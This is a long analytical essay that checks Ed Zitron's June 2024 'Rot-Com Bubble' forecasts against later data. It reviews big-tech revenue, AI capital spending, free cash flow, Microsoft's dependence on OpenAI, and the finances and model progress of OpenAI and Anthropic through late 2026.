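# Ed Zitron's "The Rot-Com Bubble" (2024): the forecast and how it has turned out

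## June 2024: what the essay argued and what it forecast

*The Rot-Com Bubble* is an essay that the technology critic Ed Zitron published on 3 June 2024 in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. Zitron argues that the technology industry has run out of huge new markets to enter, that executives now pitch generative AI to investors instead, and that the resulting bubble "will inevitably pop". Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code or video, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By "Rot-Com bubble" Zitron means all the technology valuations and investment based on the assumption that another huge market will always turn up. The Carnegie Endowment, in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, describes him as "among the first to call AI a bubble", but AI is only part of the bubble he described in June 2024.

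Zitron was born in England and worked as a video games journalist before moving into public relations. He founded the agency EZPR in 2013 and still runs it, has written the newsletter since 2020, and hosts a podcast called Better Offline. He made the essay's argument in two podcast episodes in the same week. The second, *The Rot-Com Bust* (2024), came out on 7 June, and the podcast reran the material in June 2026. Sherwood News, a business site, ran a shorter version headed *No More Worlds Left to Conquer*. The versions differ in how sure Zitron sounds, which matters for the forecasts. He says in the podcast that he works with start-ups every day, so he has some professional interest in his proposal that venture capital go to small young companies instead of large ones.

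The essay's underlying idea dates from February 2023, when Zitron's *The Rot Economy* argued that investors had stopped caring whether a company was a good business and looked only at growth. One of its main examples was Meta, whose shares investors sold in 2022 while it spent heavily on the metaverse, a planned virtual world. They bought the shares again after Mark Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people and promised a "year of efficiency", even though the metaverse division had lost $13.7 billion. A year later, *Software Has Eaten The Media* extended the complaint to AI. It called the industry's obsession with AI "a symptom of rot" and said Google was replacing its phone assistant with the Gemini chatbot to satisfy investors. The June essay added that the companies had nothing better to offer because the markets they had relied on for growth were becoming saturated.

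Technology shares were expensive when the essay appeared. One share of the chip maker Nvidia cost more than $1,000, up from less than $3 in 2010. (Nvidia split its shares days later, which lowered the price of each share without changing the company's total market value.) Investors valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about $80 billion. But new AI products were having problems. Google had just put AI answers at the top of its search results, and some of them recommended glue and rocks as food or repeated stories from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, as fact. Microsoft had announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search three months of their own activity. Security researchers had already written software that could steal the Recall database, and Britain's privacy regulator was making enquiries.

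### How the argument runs

Zitron starts from the way technology companies used to grow, by opening one new market after another: search engines, smartphones and apps, social media, cloud computing, streaming, and electric cars. The number of people online nearly tripled over the same years. He calls the largest of these markets "hyper-growth" markets, meaning they could add tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to a company's revenue. His model case is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, which by his figures was on course for $600 million of revenue in all of 2010 and took in about $24 billion in the first quarter of 2024 alone. After enough of these successes, investors and executives came to assume that new ones would keep coming at regular intervals.

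Zitron thinks the run ended around 2018 or 2019. Most people in the rich world who will ever go online already have, a state he calls "Max Internet", and new products began to feel "iterative rather than innovative". The industry then tried several replacements. Promoters said NFTs, digital certificates of ownership, would take over from physical collectibles, and cryptocurrency from money. Zuckerberg renamed Facebook after the metaverse and spent $36 billion on it, but people did not buy virtual land or hold meetings there. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2021 that he "could not overstate" what a breakthrough the metaverse was, and Microsoft dropped it two years later.

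Investors still wanted growth. Zitron argues that Google, Meta and Amazon could run steady, profitable businesses that grow slowly or not at all, but that shareholders would punish them for it. He traces this attitude to venture capital and quotes the investor Ben Horowitz, who wrote in 2010 that getting stuck with a small company was "worse than startup hell", even if it brought in more cash than it spent.

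Generative AI arrived at this point with what NFTs lacked, "the hint of utility, the scent of a product", and executives could present it as the next Amazon Web Services. Zitron grants that the models can generate images, query data quickly (with no guarantee of accuracy) and write poetry. But he argues that these uses do not make a market large enough to keep trillion-dollar companies growing, and that nobody had yet made generative AI profitable.

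The step from there to desperation is the weakest in the essay. Zitron writes that the whole industry's alignment around an "unprofitable, unsustainable tool" is "proof that things are getting desperate". But companies also converge on good technologies. They all wrote smartphone apps, and Amazon's rivals followed it into cloud computing, which Zitron himself counts among the real successes. Convergence alone therefore can't show that companies are desperate. Even an executive with real doubts about AI might spend on it because missing the next platform would cost more than wasting a few billion dollars. Zitron's inference depends on his calling the tool unprofitable and unsustainable. If AI is a poor product, desperation would explain why everyone is buying it anyway, but whether it is a poor product is what's in dispute.

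Zitron also points out that Nadella, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred to talk about what AI would do one day, whereas Steve Jobs introduced the first iPhone by showing what it did. When asked how he used Microsoft's AI assistant himself, Nadella said it helped him write better emails. This is decent evidence that executives were overselling an immature product, though people do that in good times too.

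The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, also disputes this step, arguing that companies that are growing fast have no cause for desperation. Luu is answering a talk that Zitron gave in November 2024, but the objection applies equally to the June essay, and some of Luu's figures predate it. In 2023 revenue rose 16% at Meta, 9% at Google's parent Alphabet and 12% at Microsoft. Zitron could reply that a company has to find its next market before the old one stops growing, and that if its share price assumes decades of growth, the mere prospect of a slowdown is alarming. That seems right, but it only supports the claim that executives are worried, which is much milder than the "mid-life crisis" he describes.

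### The evidence that the markets were full

Zitron writes that only 100 million more people came online between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years. In the same paragraph, he relies on ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, for the number of people still offline. The 100 million figure looks wrong, because ITU's *Global offline population steadily declines to 2.6 billion people in 2023* (2023) puts the number of people online at 5.4 billion, 4.7% more than in 2022, which works out at about 240 million new users. Growth had sped up from 3.5% the year before. The number kept growing afterwards, and ITU's *Year in review 2025* puts it at 6 billion in 2025, up from a revised 5.8 billion in 2024.

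Breaking the figures down by income gives Zitron's claim more support. In high-income countries 93% of people were online in 2023, and ITU doubts that the share will ever reach 100%. The fast growth was in low-income countries, where people have least to spend. The number of users there rose 14.3% in a year but still came to only 27% of the population. "Max Internet" was therefore a fair description of the high-income countries, where technology companies find their best-paying customers.

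The essay relies mostly on traffic estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures visits to websites. Zitron reports that most of the hundred largest web properties had lost traffic since 2021. He gives the change since 2021 and over the latest year for six of the best known.

| Site | Change in visits since 2021 | Change over the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Google | −5.3% | −0.9% |
| YouTube | −3.8% | −4.4% |
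| Facebook | −27.7% | −7.7% |
| Twitter | −3.5% | −6.2% |
| Amazon | −11.6% | −2.7% |
| Twitch | −17.5% | −11.9% |

A few sites were growing over the latest year, among them Reddit (31.3%), LinkedIn (17.9%) and TikTok (11.6%).

Zitron concedes that the figures count visits, not users, and cover browsers, not apps. He says apps are unlikely to matter much for many of the sites listed. That is hard to accept for Facebook and YouTube, since a person who switches from the website to the phone app is no longer counted, even if they use the service as much as before. He also allows that the companies might still be gaining users, but within a few lines he concludes that "fewer people than ever are actually visiting their platforms", which cannot be inferred from a count of visits.

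The 2021 starting point is also a problem, because many people were still at home during the pandemic and visits were likely to fall somewhat from that level. Zitron answers that Similarweb's data show the decline beginning in 2019, but he gives no figures for the years before 2021. The figures he does give don't show a steady decline at every site. Visits to YouTube and Twitter fell more in the latest year than over the whole period since 2021, so both sites must have been slightly above their 2021 level a year before he wrote.

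Luu, also responding to the November 2024 talk, would discard the estimates altogether. In Luu's experience, third-party traffic numbers are "quite inaccurate" and good only for rough comparisons of scale, and most estimates of Facebook's monthly users were rising while Zitron was citing a fall. The objection goes somewhat too far. Jansen, Jung and Salminen (2022), in *Measuring user interactions with websites*, compared Similarweb with Google Analytics, which records traffic from inside a site, for 86 websites in 26 countries. Similarweb's average was 19.4% too low for total visits and 38.7% too low for unique visitors. But the two services' figures were highly correlated on both measures, and Jansen and colleagues consider Similarweb a workable substitute for ranking sites.

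If Similarweb undercounts traffic by the same proportion every year, the percentage change is unaffected. But the comparison used averages over a single year, so it doesn't show how consistently Similarweb tracks one site over time. If the undercount drifts by a few points, that could explain all of Google's 5.3% fall, but it could hardly explain Facebook's 27.7%. Most likely, people were opening some of the large websites, especially Facebook, in a browser less often than in 2021. This falls far short of showing that growth is over for the companies that own them, which can earn more from each visit or sell something else.

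### The six forecasts

Most of the forecasts come near the end of the essay, and Zitron gives no date for any of them. The ones about AI spending and AI's importance can be checked at any time. Those about giant companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the pursuit of growth describe what happens after the bubble pops, so earlier events can make them look unlikely but cannot refute them.

1. The bubble "will inevitably pop", and the immediate consequences "will be catastrophic". Zitron names no size of fall, no share index and no list of companies, and does not say for whom it will be catastrophic. No amount of waiting can prove this wrong. A severe enough crash could bear it out. "Market correction" is a reader's summary of the forecast, and a misleading one. By market convention a correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%; neither term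 appears in the essay. Technology shares drop by 10% often enough that anyone who predicts a correction and sets no deadline is almost sure to be right. Zitron predicted something much worse. In the podcast Zitron adds that the pop may take out one of the big technology firms, perhaps in a "slow bleed", while the Sherwood News version omits "catastrophic" and keeps "the inevitable pop". One related claim in the essay does have a date: Zitron says that the bubble "has begun to deflate" already, in June 2024.

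2. Until the pop, companies and investors will plough billions into AI hardware and software. This is the easiest forecast to test. Companies publish their capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The figures to watch are those of the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. It is also the least daring, since they were spending billions in June 2024 already. And it does little for the rest of the argument, because spending would rise just the same if AI were turning into a great business.

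3. There will be "far fewer" companies worth $100 billion or a trillion dollars, though "many, many" worth $100 million or a billion. Anyone can count companies by market capitalisation. What the essay lacks is a starting number and a year for the recount, and it is unclear whether Zitron expects existing giants to shrink or only fewer new ones to appear. He hedges this one with "likely".

4. "Generative AI is not going to change the world", and it is not a hyper-growth market. The first half has no agreed test. The second has a fairly good one, because a hyper-growth market shows up as tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Zitron also comes close to setting tests of his own when he asks whether the companies have made the models cheaper, cured them of inventing facts, found enough data to train GPT-5 or earned a profit, and when he says there is no reason to pick up a chatbot every day.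 All of these have answers by now. He leaves room for AI of some other kind to change the world, only not "in the hands of Sam Altman and OpenAI, or Anthropic". The podcast goes further, with a prediction that generative AI will probably never do much more than it did in June 2024. For Sherwood News, Zitron softened the essay's line to "probably not going to change the world".

5. When the bubble bursts, the large companies that have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic will absorb them, as Microsoft absorbed the AI start-up Inflection. The outcome would be easy to recognise, with one complication. Microsoft never bought Inflection. In March 2024 it hired most of the staff and paid to license the models, so a deal of that kind would count even if the company survived in name. Zitron introduces the forecast with "I imagine", and the Sherwood News version leaves Anthropic out.

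6. Technology companies will have to give up their pursuit of growth "whether they like it or not". This is the outcome Zitron hopes for, and the hardest to check, since it concerns what managers and shareholders want. The nearest thing to a sign would be a large technology company that settles for flat sales and steady profits, improves the products it already has, and keeps its shareholders while doing so.

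## June 2024 to October 2026: growth and spending at the largest technology companies

Sales at the largest technology companies grew faster after June 2024. If the companies had run out of growth by then, their sales should have started to flatten soon afterwards. Luu sets out the revenue and operating profit of Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, three companies that Zitron had described as unable to grow. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before tax, interest and gains on investments. The percentages give the change from a year earlier, and Luu converts Microsoft's figures to calendar years.

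| Period | Meta revenue | Meta profit | Alphabet revenue | Alphabet profit | Microsoft revenue | Microsoft profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $135bn (+16%) | $47bn (+62%) | $307bn (+9%) | $84bn (+13%) | $228bn (+12%) | $101bn (+21%) |
| 2024 | $165bn (+22%) | $69bn (+48%) | $350bn (+14%) | $112bn (+33%) | $262bn (+15%) | $118bn (+17%) |
| 2025 | $201bn (+22%) | $83bn (+20%) | $403bn (+15%) | $129bn (+15%) | $305bn (+17%) | $143bn (+21%) |
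| First half of 2026 | $117bn (+30%) | $42bn (+10%) | $230bn (+23%) | $80bn (+30%) | $173bn (+18%) | $79bn (+19%) |

From 2023 to 2025, revenue grew 49% at Meta (about 22% a year), 31% at Alphabet (about 15%) and 34% at Microsoft (about 16%). Operating profit grew faster than revenue at all three. Microsoft's annual report, which uses a July-to-June year, agrees with Luu's figures. It shows revenue rising 15% in the year to June 2025 and 18% in the year to June 2026, to $331.8 billion.

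Growth continued in the latest quarter, the third of 2026. Alphabet's revenue rose 25% to $127.6 billion and its operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its net income fell because its shareholdings in other companies lost value. Meta's revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). But Meta's profit has begun to lag its sales. In July Meta (2026) forecast total expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for the year, roughly 40% more than in 2025. It had said earlier in the year that infrastructure would cause most of the increase.

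Luu argues from these figures that the companies had no reason to be desperate. Luu was answering a talk that called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that none of these companies "really know how to grow". Even if Google's search engine had stopped growing, Luu argues, YouTube and Google Cloud could have kept the company growing. Luu adds that the reasoning would still be wrong if Meta were dying but hadn't died yet, because a supposed drop in Facebook's audience was never going to cause a change that large.

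This growth shows that the companies weren't dying. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because executives in June 2024 couldn't know the next two years' results. If most of the later growth came from AI, the figures would fit Zitron's account quite well, because the companies would have needed a new market and found one.

### How much of the growth came from AI

Meta's results are the hardest to reconcile with Zitron's forecast. In the third quarter of 2025, advertising brought in $50.1 billion of its $51.2 billion in revenue, and PPC Land reports that advertising revenue had grown 26% in a year. Meta showed 14% more ads and charged 10% more for each. AI may have helped it choose which ads to show, but the growth came from a market Meta had been in for years. Zitron had suggested in the essay that Google and Facebook were squeezing more money out of each visit to make up for falling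 traffic. He was probably right that they were doing this, but he badly underestimated how much more they could make.

Alphabet depends more on AI. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Xinhua attributes to demand for AI from businesses. Cloud accounted for about three-fifths of Alphabet's revenue growth and about four-fifths of its growth in operating profit. Revenue from the rest of the company still grew by about 11%, faster than Alphabet as a whole grew in 2023.

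Growth in Google's search revenue, however, slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Some investors fear that AI is taking business from the search engine. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from the company's filing that clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. Pichai says that AI is making people search more and that the number of queries is growing at its fastest rate in five years. Both could be true if people are searching more but clicking on fewer ads per search.

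Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, passed $100 billion in annual revenue in the year to June 2026, up 41%. It accounted for nearly three-fifths of the company's growth that year, and its own growth rose to 48% in the following quarter. Azure also hosts ordinary websites and databases, so only part of its growth came from AI. OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June, about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. That puts Microsoft's total AI sales at about $34 billion. Even if all of that had been new that year, the rest of Microsoft would have grown by almost 6%. Some older businesses shrank in the quarter to June, with revenue down 10% at the games business Xbox and 7% in Windows licences and devices.

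So Zitron's premise still holds in one form. Without AI, Alphabet and Microsoft look like large, healthy companies growing at perhaps 6% to 11% a year, which would disappoint shareholders who have paid for much more. But if AI demand is what raises their growth to 18% or 25%, then AI is starting to look like the hyper-growth market he forecast it wouldn't become. Both claims can be true only if the demand is in some way not real, and the best argument for that concerns who the customers are.

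### OpenAI as investment and customer

The largest cloud companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also their customers. In his August essay *Burst Damage*, Zitron (2024) called the two "effectively big tech's welfare recipients" because Microsoft, Google and Amazon were supplying them with money and computing power. Critics call it circular financing when a seller funds its own customer.

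Money that Microsoft invests in OpenAI can return to Microsoft as revenue. Microsoft has promised OpenAI $13.0 billion in return for a stake of about 25%, and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June 2026, according to *Microsoft* (techstock01, 2026), a summary of the company's annual report. Microsoft recorded this money as an investment, so paying it out didn't reduce operating profit. If OpenAI then spends one of those dollars renting Azure's computers, Microsoft records a dollar of Azure revenue, though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. Microsoft also bears the expense of running the computers.

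The amounts limit how much this can explain. OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in a single year, for computing and a share of OpenAI's sales. That is about twice what Microsoft has invested in OpenAI in total. Microsoft had invested $11.7 billion by December 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of an earlier filing, so it added only about $0.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of what OpenAI now spends at Microsoft must therefore come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

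Dependence on one customer is the bigger worry, and it is clearest in sales that Microsoft has signed but not yet delivered. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* puts this contracted future revenue at $368 billion in June 2025 and $678 billion a year later. Of the increase, $233 billion came in the last three months of 2025, when Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that the total grew 84% over the year, but only 25% without OpenAI. If the 2025 figure included no OpenAI contracts, other customers' contracts grew to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion for OpenAI. Any OpenAI contracts in the 2025 figure would make its share larger. OpenAI therefore accounts for at least about a third of Microsoft's contracted revenue, and that share excludes contracts with Anthropic.

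However, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said on the same call that nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than the companies building the most advanced models. Those customers also accounted for all of the growth in contracted revenue between March and June 2026. OpenAI therefore accounts for a small part of Microsoft's current cloud revenue, but most of its AI revenue and a large part of the revenue it expects later. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft's reported sales would fall by less than a tenth, but it would be left with data centres it had built for a customer that no longer needed them.

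### Capital spending, 2024 to 2027

Forecast 2 was that companies would keep putting billions into AI until the bubble popped. Charles Fitzgerald tracks the hyperscalers' capital spending on his blog, Platformonomics. His totals in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. In the third quarter of 2025 they spent about $114 billion, a rate of more than $450 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and more than three times the quarterly average for 2024. Not all of this is for AI, but the companies say most of the increase is. The cash flow statement in Microsoft's annual report shows the same acceleration, with spending on property and equipment rising from $44.5 billion in the year to June 2024 to $64.6 billion the next year and $115.9 billion the year after that.

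The companies also raised their plans for 2026 as the year went on.

| Company | Capex planned for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft's figure understates the increase. In April the company expected to spend about $190 billion. In July it cut that forecast to $175 billion without changing its plans, because it now assumed that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. Under accounting rules, the longer lifespan means that many of its future leases no longer count as capex. Microsoft later cut the forecast to $170 billion because suppliers were delivering data-centre capacity late. Under the old accounting, the four companies' total for 2026 would be about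 $15 billion higher.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly", and Microsoft expects its own to grow in the financial year to June 2027. Fitzgerald thinks combined 2027 spending of a trillion dollars is likely. The companies have already committed much of the money. At the end of September, Alphabet had commitments of $1.08 trillion for future purchases, leases and other obligations, some extending past 2031.

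Forecast 2 has therefore come true, and "billions" was a large understatement. Zitron earns only modest credit for it because it was the safest of the six forecasts. Only two months later, in August 2024, he wrote that investors would put the cloud companies under "serious pressure" to cut back, and that if none of them changed course within three months, the boom could last another quarter. In the same essay he said he would count the bubble as popped if the major cloud companies publicly and significantly cut their spending on generative AI, a test the June essay lacked. None of them had done so by October 2026.

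### What the spending has done to free cash flow

Operating profit understates the cost of this spending because companies spread the price of a server over the years they expect to use it, about six in Alphabet's case. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Microsoft's depreciation more than doubled in two years, from $15.2 billion to $34.3 billion, but was still less than a third of what it spent on property and equipment in the latest year. The rest will reduce profits in later years, whether or not the expected demand appears.

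Free cash flow, the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital expenditure, is a better measure of the strain. In the year to June 2024, Microsoft generated $118.5 billion from operations and spent $44.5 billion on capital expenditure, which left $74.1 billion. In the year to June 2026, it generated $182.9 billion and spent $115.9 billion, which left $67.0 billion. Its operating cash flow rose 54% over those two years, while its free cash flow fell about 10%.

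Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Microsoft had the strongest free cash flow of the four. The other three all spent more cash than they generated in the latest quarter. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, although a European fine and a build-up of stock for its chip business made the figure worse. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

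The best evidence for Zitron in the companies' accounts is the change in how they pay for AI. In June 2024 they could pay for it out of what their older businesses earned and have plenty left over. By late 2026 three of them were drawing on savings or borrowing, and they planned to spend more. A fall in AI demand would now do these companies real damage, which was much less true when Zitron wrote. The spending isn't necessarily a mistake. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October, "We can fund this plan," and Amazon also spent heavily on its first cloud data centres before they paid off.

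### Trillion-dollar companies and the pursuit of growth

In June 2024 six technology companies were worth more than a trillion dollars: Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Forecast 3 is that there will be far fewer. At least two of the six were still worth well over a trillion dollars in the second half of 2026. Alphabet lost $500 billion in value when its shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October, so it was worth about $3.8 trillion before the fall and more than $3.3 trillion after it. Microsoft's shares were trading in July at about 20 times its expected yearly earnings, according to techstock01, which puts the company's value above $2 trillion. If Zitron meant that the giants would shrink, these two would each have to lose more than half their value before the forecast began to come true.

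None of the large companies has given up pursuing growth, which forecast 6 says they will have to do. Jassy told investors that Amazon Web Services could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and could take in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Investors are still as impatient as Zitron said they were. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever just after the company reported 25% growth in revenue, partly because Search grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%.

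## June 2024 to autumn 2026: generative AI's usefulness and the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic

The hyperscalers' return on their investment depends on what people will pay for generative AI. Zitron expected very little. In the June essay, he asked when the "big moment that changes everything" would arrive and answered that "it isn't coming".

### Better models that still guess

Models can now do far more than they could in June 2024. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working hours, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software jobs with checkable answers. An AI proof of the Riemann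 hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, also appeared in November 2026.

Luu doesn't think METR's benchmark means much, but sees the same improvement in everyday programming. Luu says a model can now, with a few minutes of human attention, write a new text-search engine and build it into an existing tool, work that would once have cost at least a million dollars in programmers' time.

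Zitron's podcast prediction that AI would barely improve was therefore wrong, and he was slow to notice. In January 2026 he still described the models as "basically the same as they were a year ago", though Luu notes that he admitted to limited improvement in the middle of the year.

Part of Zitron's mistake concerned training data. He assumed that GPT-5 would need about five times as much as GPT-4, and doubted that OpenAI could find it. OpenAI released GPT-5 anyway and has since replaced it. Luu points out that developers can generate practice problems whose answers a computer checks, so the supply of text on the internet doesn't limit what a model can learn. Checking also limits the damage from errors, because a coding model can run its program and try again if a test fails.

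Nobody has eliminated the errors, however. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59%. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. A model that knew almost everything but never admitted ignorance would score close to 100%, so Astra's 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers are false.

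Models also do worse on work that is hard to grade. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

### Who uses it and who pays

Prices fell quickly as models became more capable. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026), a critique of Zitron in an online magazine, estimates that a model as capable as GPT-4 costs about a thousandth of what GPT-4 cost at its release. By April 2026, more than half of Americans were using a chatbot at least weekly, and about 30% of Fortune 500 companies had contracts with one of the leading AI start-ups. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, though only 50 million of them paid. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that people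 had no enduring reason to use a chatbot every day.

Usage figures can overstate how useful a product is when people get it free or bundled with something else. Anthropic's sales are better evidence. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of its revenue comes from charging customers for the amount of text and data its models process, with less from subscriptions, so a company that signs up for Claude but doesn't use it pays little. Some of the use may still be wasteful. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes a programmer who says that managers push AI on staff to look modern, and that heavy users will eventually switch to cheaper open models. The loss of heavy users seems the more serious risk, because it could happen even if customers are using AI sensibly.

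### The cost of running a model and the cost of training one

Each answer from a model uses computing power, so the cost of running it rises with use. Training happens mostly before the model has customers, and costs the same however many people use it. This difference matters for Zitron's argument because enough growth can eventually repay the cost of training if customers pay more than it costs to serve them, but if they pay less, growth bankrupts the company faster.

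Zitron had long maintained that customers pay less than it costs to serve them. In November 2025 he said on a podcast that OpenAI's running costs alone were two or three times its revenue. In June 2026 someone leaked him the company's audited accounts, and he published the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
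| Revenue | $3.7bn | $13.1bn |
| Cost of serving customers | $2.7bn | $7.5bn |
| Research and development, including training | $7.8bn | $19.2bn |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1bn | $5.7bn |
| Administration | $0.9bn | $1.6bn |
| Operating loss | $8.8bn | $20.9bn |

Zitron added little commentary beyond calling the losses "astronomical" and saying he wasn't sure how OpenAI could ever become sustainable. His headline compares a net loss of $5.1 billion in 2024 with one of $38.5 billion in 2025, but the second figure includes a large accounting charge. Some of OpenAI's investors held rights that could turn into shares, which accountants treat as a debt. When the company became more valuable, this debt grew by $41.6 billion without any cash leaving the company. The operating loss is a better guide, and it grew 2.4-fold while revenue grew 3.5-fold.

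The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that the same accounts refute Zitron's explanation for OpenAI's losses. In Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* (2026), he calculates OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Both are well above zero, even though OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Lovely doesn't claim that OpenAI's business is sustainable. The company expects to lose $115 billion before it turns a profit, nearly four times what Uber lost.

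Lovely is clearly right about the cost of serving customers. But he also says OpenAI profits from each new paying customer, which the accounts don't establish. OpenAI also has to find those customers, and in 2025 it spent slightly more on sales and marketing than the $5.6 billion it had left after serving them. One of Lovely's readers raised much the same objection.

One year's accounts also make it hard to judge whether training pays for itself, because OpenAI spent much of its 2025 research budget on models it would sell later. Epoch AI therefore followed a single model, GPT-5, through its whole life. According to The Argument, Epoch added up the revenue from subscriptions, business contracts and sales to software developers while GPT-5 was on the market, then compared the total with the cost of running the model and with the cost of developing it. GPT-5 earned more than it cost to run,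 but OpenAI replaced it before the surplus had repaid its development.

A cruder version of the same calculation, which uses the leaked accounts and leaves out marketing, fits Epoch's result. The $5.6 billion surplus from 2025 would have covered about 70% of research spending in 2024, but only 29% of the much larger research spending in 2025.

According to Lovely, Zitron now argues that training costs should be deducted when calculating gross margin. Accountants don't define gross margin that way, but his economic argument has some merit. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A company in that position can't stop training and rely on its existing models for revenue, so training is more like a recurring expense than a one-off investment.

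### Anthropic's profit and OpenAI's missed targets

Anthropic has come close to covering the costs of both training and running its models. In early 2025 it earned about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, including training, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). It made its first operating profit that quarter, $974 million.

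Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Headlines have reported much larger losses, including $42 billion for 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to the same kind of revaluation that increased OpenAI's loss, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over those six months.

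OpenAI is in a weaker position. On 3 December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months at a rate of about $50 billion a year, roughly 20% below what the company had expected. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI answered that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that the annual rate of its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. An annual rate is the revenue from a short period, sometimes a single day, multiplied up to a year. OpenAI won't say which period it uses, so the $50 billion is less reliable than the audited figures for 2025.

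The table compares the two companies. Anthropic's figures come mostly from its prospectus, and OpenAI's latest ones mostly from press reports.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13.1bn | $4.6bn |
| Latest revenue, as an annual rate | about $50bn | about $68bn |
| Latest result | expects to use up $45bn of cash in 2026 | operating loss of $0.6bn in the third quarter |
| Cash available | over $130bn | $147bn, including a credit line |
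| Spending commitments | about $750bn for computing | $895bn, mostly for computing |
| Valuation | $1.25tn sought from investors | about $1.75tn on its first day of trading |
| Stock market listing | planned for 2027 | 19 November 2026 |

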